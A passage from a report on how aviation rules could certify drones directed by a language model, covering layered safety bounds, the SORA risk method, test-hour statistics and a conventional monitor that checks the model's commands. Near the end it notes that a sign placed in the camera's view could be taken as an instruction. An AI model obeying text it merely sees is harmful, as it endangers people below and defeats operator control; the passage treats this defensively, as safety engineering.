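P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

With 99% for the user layer, 99.9% for the operational layer and 99.9999% for the functional layer, the system is safe at least 98.9% of the time. A perfect functional layer would barely raise that figure, because it can't correct a misunderstood request.

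This bound doesn't assume independence. Bensalem and colleagues also give a sharper version that adds the probabilities of two layers failing together, but as printed it isn't a valid lower bound when all three can fail at once. Suppose the layers share a language model that makes all three fail together in one run out of 100, and they never fail otherwise. A designer would want to rely on the sharper version in this case, but it gives a safety of 100%, while the true figure is 99%.

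The three layers guard against different dangers, so a failure in any of them counts as a failure of the system. When their failures coincide, the system fails less often than it would if they happened separately. Shared failures are more harmful in a planner with a checker, because the checker can't catch the planner's mistakes if it fails at the same time. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the robot's physical motion, so that it doesn't depend on the language model at all.

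The proposal is a position paper with no flight tests. It leaves open how to estimate the probabilities when each step of a task depends on the steps before it, and how to keep a cautious layer from blocking every action. For an aircraft, conventional code could implement the functional layer and much of the operational one. The user layer would still have to interpret language, and engineers would have to estimate its error rate by sampling.

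## Unmanned aircraft, where requirements are less strict

The error rates that engineers can establish by sampling are usually too high for an airliner but may be acceptable for a small drone. Nobody is on board, so a crash kills someone only if the drone hits a person on the ground or another aircraft. Because that risk depends on who is below and what else is flying, authorities set many requirements for the flight rather than the drone. The same drone may need 300 hours of evidence in one place and 30,000 in another.

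### Three categories of drone flight

The European Union divides drone flights into three categories. The open category is for drones under 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight, no higher than 120 metres and away from crowds. The pilot needs no authorisation but must be able to take over from any automation. The certified category covers flights that carry people and flights of large drones over crowds. As in crewed aviation, both the aircraft and the operator need a certificate. Most other flights belong to the specific category, where the operator usually has to submit a risk assessment to the national authority.

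The usual method for this is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) describes the current version, 2.5, which EASA adopted in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). JARUS intends the method for all levels of automation, so a company can use it for a drone that a language model directs.

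### How a flight gets its SAIL

Suppose a company has an inspection drone 90 centimetres across, with a top speed of 20 metres per second. An operator types what to inspect, a language model chooses the waypoints, and an ordinary autopilot flies to them. The first job is at a fenced refinery in the countryside. SORA has ten steps:

1. The company describes the flight and the volume of air that the drone will use.
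2. It finds the ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. A drone this small gets class 1 over ground where the operator keeps strangers out, and class 2 where fewer than five people live per square kilometre. Each tenfold rise in density adds one, up to class 7 over dense crowds. The refinery gets class 1.
3. The company can lower the class with measures such as a parachute. The refinery flight doesn't need any.
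4. It finds the air risk class, from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d (many). Low flights over open country usually get class b.
5. It can lower this class too, for example by flying only at quiet times.
6. It decides how the drone will avoid other aircraft. A pilot who can see the drone is enough in any class. Without one, the drone needs detection equipment that matches the class.
7. It looks up the two classes in a table, which gives the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. Classes 1 and b give SAIL II.
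8. It checks who is within about five kilometres, in case the drone flies away, and works out how reliable the measures that keep it inside its volume must be.
9. It finds out how much evidence the SAIL requires for each of 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and reliable design.
10. It collects the evidence in one file for the authority.

The area in step 2 includes a buffer around the operational volume. The simplest rule makes this buffer as wide as the drone's flying height. For a flight at 60 metres, the company has to keep strangers out of a buffer 60 metres wide, or the refinery no longer qualifies as class 1.

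The second job uses the same drone and language model as the refinery job, but the task is to inspect chimneys in a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, which raises the ground risk class to 5. Most people there are under roofs that a drone this small can't break through, so the company can lower the class to 4. The air risk class over a town is normally c, but it drops to b if a pilot watches the drone. The flight then gets SAIL III, or SAIL IV if nobody watches the drone.

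The SAIL can also be too low for the danger. JARUS counts only deaths among people who aren't involved in the flight, which excludes refinery workers who have accepted the risk, and it leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment. The refinery flight has the lower SAIL, even though a drone that falls onto a gas pipe could do far more harm than one that falls into a garden.

### What each SAIL allows

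The safety target at every level is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The SAIL determines how often the company may lose control of the drone. JARUS defines a loss of control as a situation whose outcome depends largely on luck, or which the planned contingency procedures can't handle. The definition includes crashes, exits from the permitted volume and unplanned flight terminations, such as cutting the motors in an emergency.

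In its replies to comments on a test method for drones, EASA links each SAIL to a permitted rate of 10^(−SAIL) losses of control per flight hour. Draft guidance from CASA, Australia's aviation authority, gives the same rate for SAIL IV, 10^(−4). JARUS describes the SAIL as "not quantitative", because in practice it selects a set of safety objectives that should lead to such a rate.

| SAIL | Losses of control per flight hour | Average deaths that meet the target | Hours without a loss that show the rate, at 95% confidence |
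|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1e-1 | 1 per 100,000 losses | 30 |
| II | 1e-2 | 1 per 10,000 losses | 300 |
| III | 1e-3 | 1 per 1,000 losses | 3,000 |
| IV | 1e-4 | 1 per 100 losses | 30,000 |
| V | 1e-5 | 1 per 10 losses | 300,000 |
| VI | 1e-6 | 1 per loss | 3 million |

A company that flew 1,000 hours a year at SAIL II could lose control of its drone ten times a year and still be within the limit, because most of the safety comes from flying over empty ground.

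The definition also makes a language model easier to judge. Flight records show whether the drone crashed or left its volume, so testers don't need to decide what the operator meant. If the model sends the drone to photograph the wrong chimney, the customer gets a useless photograph, but the company hasn't lost control of the drone.

Requirements for small crewed aeroplanes fall between those for drones and airliners. The FAA's guidance allows a catastrophic failure condition once in a million flight hours in a single-engine piston aeroplane of up to 2,700 kilograms. The limit falls in steps to one in a billion for commuter aircraft. The reasoning is similar to that for airliners. Light aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours of flight in poor visibility, and their systems caused about a tenth of these, or about one per 100,000 hours. Dividing that rate among ten possible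 failure conditions gives one in a million hours for each.

At 60 decisions an hour, showing a failure rate of 1e-6 per hour takes 180 million decisions without a failure. At 1,000 tokens per decision and $1 per million tokens, the test would cost $180,000. But passing it wouldn't satisfy the objectives of development assurance level C, which the guidance also calls for when a software failure could be catastrophic, even in the smallest class of aircraft.

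### Approval from 3,000 hours of flying

For drones, authorities accept test results in place of some of this development evidence. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) describes the functional-test-based method in *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*. A designer flies the drone under realistic conditions without a failure for 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II, 3,000 for SAIL III and 30,000 for SAIL IV. Operators can use these results in their own applications.

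The required test hours follow from the rule that n hours without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the hourly failure rate. For SAIL III, 3,000 hours gives a bound of 1e-3, the permitted rate. Italy's aviation authority told EASA that it couldn't see how a limit of one in 1,000 hours led to 3,000 hours of testing. Testing for three times as long provides the 95% confidence. A drone that loses control once in 1,000 hours on average would have a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test and a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-hour test.

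A good drone can also fail the test. To have an even chance of passing, it must lose control no more than about once in 4,300 hours on average, and for a 95% chance, no more than once in 58,000. EASA has replied that after a failure the applicant can fly more tests. With one loss of control, the 95% upper bound on the rate falls to 1e-3 per hour after about 4,740 hours. But if the applicant uses this longer test only after failing the shorter one, a drone whose true rate is exactly 1e-3 gets two chances, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

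The CAA also lets operators use their operating experience to qualify for a higher SAIL. In its example, an operator with approval for SAIL II flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the operator may get approval for SAIL III and fly over areas with up to 5,000. The inspection company could therefore start with villages and later seek approval to fly over the town.

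It also creates a statistical problem. If the operator could restart the count after each loss of control, a drone at the limit would complete a clean run of 3,000 hours after about 19,000 hours on average. A hundred drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would log that many hours in ten weeks. The CAA partly guards against this by requiring that the root cause of every loss of control during a test campaign be investigated. If the designer then changes the drone, an analysis has to show which earlier hours still count.

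The method has a narrower scope in the EU. EASA accepts test hours as evidence for operating procedures up to SAIL IV and considers the approach "not feasible" above that. Its test method for the drone's design only goes up to SAIL III. At that level, the designer may instead declare compliance by following EASA's published design methods, and sUAS News' *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* (2024) reports that anyone who prefers the test method should ask the national authority for guidance. At SAIL IV, EASA itself has to verify the design for functions such as automatic protection against pilot errors. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate.

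Some companies consider even 3,000 hours excessive. Poland's aviation authority calculated that one drone flying eight hours a day would need 375 days to fly them. EASA requires at least three aircraft, which shortens this to about four months. It also allows applicants to replace some flight hours with ground or laboratory tests. Laboratory hours could help developers of language models most, because a computer can run many simulated flights at once, but the applicant would have to convince the authority that the simulated instructions and surroundings are realistic.

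### The Matternet M2

The FAA has used test flights to certify a complete drone. In September 2022 it issued a type certificate for the Matternet M2, a delivery quadcopter that weighs about 13 kilograms with its load. Certification included a durability and reliability demonstration in which no failure was allowed to lead to a loss of control, an exit from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

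The FAA's published criteria require the applicant to report every flight a test aircraft makes once it has started the test campaign, so the applicant can't leave out the bad ones. The flights must cover the full range of weights, winds, temperatures and routes, including the worst combinations. They must not require exceptional piloting skill, and the applicant must maintain the test aircraft exactly as described in the customer manual.

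Matternet had to verify by testing all software that could affect safe operation, control every change to it and record every defect. The criteria did not require Matternet to meet the objectives of DO-178C. This is probably the best precedent in aviation for approving a language model, because the software criterion can be met without reading the code. But the M2 runs conventional software, from which engineers can derive sensible tests. The FAA also accepted this evidence for a light aircraft with strict operating limits.

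ASTM's (2020) standard for planning these demonstrations has similar restrictions. It assumes development is complete and the configuration is stable. It covers low-risk drones that have a kinetic energy of at most 25,000 foot-pounds (about 34,000 joules) and a pilot who can intervene over a radio link. An M2 flying at 20 metres per second has about 2,600 joules.

### The American rule for flights out of sight

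CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones in the United States still need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for such flights. Under the proposal, drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from designated places with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards the FAA accepts, instead of applying for type certificates.

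The FAA missed President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over whether a drone or a crewed aircraft must give way at low altitude. The FAA sent its final text to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). That review was still under way on 3 December, with another deadline due that month, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Until the FAA publishes the rule and accepts standards under it, a company can't know what Part 108 would require of a language model.

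### Whether a language model can meet the test conditions

The CAA counts test hours only if the drone in service has the same configuration as the drone tested, or if the designer confirms that any differences don't matter. The tests must also cover everything the operator intends to do, with the same procedures, crew training and maintenance.

A company can keep the configuration fixed only if it runs its own copy of the model. Even then, any update may mean that earlier flight hours no longer count. If so, ten drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need nearly four months to log another 3,000.

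Crew training helps the language model more than it helps an ordinary autopilot. The company can train its operators to name the structure, the side and the height in every instruction, and the authorisation requires them to follow that procedure. As a result, instructions in service will resemble those in the test much more closely than if anyone could give instructions and word them however they liked.

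The range of conditions is harder to define. The CAA wants tests at the limits and corners of the flight envelope. Engineers can find these limits for wind and weight but not for language. The company could test misspelled, contradictory and incomplete instructions. It could also run what the CAA calls induced failure tests, for example by having the map service return an empty answer. None of these tests would show that the testers had found the worst instruction.

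The most serious obstacle is the warning in the CAA's guidance that operating hours may not allow an accurate analysis of software. For systems that contain software, the guidance recommends methods such as model checking, development assurance, and condition and decision coverage, to a degree appropriate to the SAIL. Read strictly, the warning means that 3,000 clean hours are not sufficient evidence for the language model, and the recommended methods don't work on its weights.

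The warning makes sense for software with a hidden fault that appears only under a rare trigger. Such a fault matters less at SAIL III than it would in an airliner, because a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 hours accounts for only a tenth of the permitted rate. But the trigger could become more common after the test, when the company moves to a new town or hires operators who phrase things differently. An authority could reasonably accept the test hours for one site and one trained crew, but not for others.

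### The inspection drone, with and without a monitor

Suppose the model issues 60 commands an hour. Without a monitor, every unsafe command causes a loss of control. With one, a small conventional program checks each command and makes the drone hover if the command breaks a rule. The company has already sampled 3,000 of the model's commands and found no unsafe ones, so at most about one command in 1,000 is unsafe, with 95% confidence. This table shows the evidence it needs, again at 95% confidence, if the whole permitted rate is available for the model's mistakes. The 3,000 sampled commands count towards the totals without a monitor and already cover SAIL I. With a monitor, the company needs the catches in addition to those commands:

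| SAIL | Without a monitor: commands in a row, none unsafe | With a monitor: unsafe commands in a row, all caught |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1,800 | None |
| II | 18,000 | 17 |
| III | 180,000 | 180 |
| IV | 1.8 million | 1,800 |
| V | 18 million | 18,000 |
| VI | 180 million | 180,000 |

For SAIL III, for example, one unsafe command in 1,000 means 0.06 unsafe commands an hour. The limit is 0.001 losses of control an hour, so the monitor may miss at most one unsafe command in 60, and 180 catches in a row would show that it meets this requirement. Because the company relies on two bounds, each with 95% confidence, it can be only 90% confident that both hold. Motors, batteries and radio links also cause losses of control. If the company reserves nine-tenths of the permitted rate for them, the numbers needed without a monitor rise tenfold, as do the numbers needed with a monitor from SAIL II upward.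 Test flights of the complete drone avoid this problem because they count losses of control from every cause together.

The 180 unsafe commands that the monitor catches must also be of several kinds. A proof that the monitor makes its few comparisons correctly would be stronger evidence.

The monitor must keep the drone under control when it intervenes. If it raises a false alarm on one good command in 100, it intervenes about 0.66 times an hour. If it cut the motors each time, every intervention would count as a loss of control, and the drone would exceed the limit even for SAIL I. If it makes the drone hover instead, the hover can fail at most once in about 66 uses at SAIL II, 660 at SAIL III and 6,600 at SAIL IV, assuming that the monitor catches every bad command.

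At the refinery, the company needs evidence for SAIL II. Three hundred hours of flying would include 18,000 real instructions, so the company wouldn't have to rely on simulated ones. Three drones flying five hours a day would finish in 20 days. The paperwork is light too, since many objectives at this level require only a declaration. But JARUS points to extra guidance for SAIL II drones with novel or complex features and little operating experience. A language model is an obvious example, so the authority may ask for more.

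No published test has produced this much evidence for one model. Ramos Silva and Burke flew each of eleven models about 92 times in simulation. If the flights averaged ten minutes, each model flew for about 15 hours. That is half of what SAIL I requires, even if no flight involved a loss of control.

The remaining danger at the refinery is that the drone flies over the fence and keeps going. JARUS's method assumes that a drone leaves its operational area about once in 1,000 hours and flies away entirely about once in 10,000. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), from the Dutch drone operators' association DCRO, disputes these figures. Unmanned Airspace reports that the association examined 1.4 million flight hours and found that drones left their area about once in 100,000 hours and flew away about once in a million. These drones had trained operators who followed set procedures, so the lower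 rates may not apply when a language model chooses the waypoints.

A geofence that the model can't change helps here, but only while the drone's position estimate is correct. The British accident report *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* describes a test flight in which a fault in the navigation module caused a drone to fly out of its geofenced area. The operator has since added a way to switch to other navigation sources and a clearer alert for the remote pilot. A monitor for the inspection drone would therefore need a second source of position data.

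To fly over the town with a pilot watching, the company needs 3,000 hours for SAIL III. It can collect them in less populated places first, provided the town brings no new hazards. For a language model, the town brings some that an ordinary autopilot doesn't face: the model can confuse similar street names, or treat a sign that a stranger has put up in view of the drone's camera as an instruction. Without a monitor, the company would have to show that the model handles these hazards, and the CAA's warning about software would apply in full. The strongest case that the present rules allow for a language model over a populated area is to verify a monitor by conventional methods and use the 3,000 hours to show that the complete drone works.

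The model should have no part in avoiding other aircraft. JARUS's target is less than one mid-air collision in ten million flight hours where pilots mainly keep clear of one another by sight, and less than one in a billion where air traffic controllers separate them. To show by flying that it meets even the looser target, the company would need 30 million hours without a collision. Either the watching pilot or separate detection equipment that meets its own standard has to do this job.

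If nobody watches the drone, flying over the town becomes a SAIL IV operation. In the UK, the company could in principle fly 30,000 hours as evidence. This would take ten drones three years at 1,000 hours a year each, and the company could not make any change to the model that might invalidate the earlier hours. In the EU, EASA would also examine the design, and its draft guidance on AI would restrict the model's role. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude from that draft that safety claims for an operational version of their system could not rest on the model, only on a monitor and a means of stopping the drone that have both passed their own assurance process.

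Over the centre of a large city, with up to 50,000 people per square kilometre, the ground risk class is 6 before any mitigation, which gives SAIL V. EASA doesn't accept the functional-test method at this level, even though a simulated test of 18 million commands would cost only about $18,000 in tokens at the same price as before. The drone needs a type certificate, and the company would have to agree with EASA on how to show that the language model is fit for its role.
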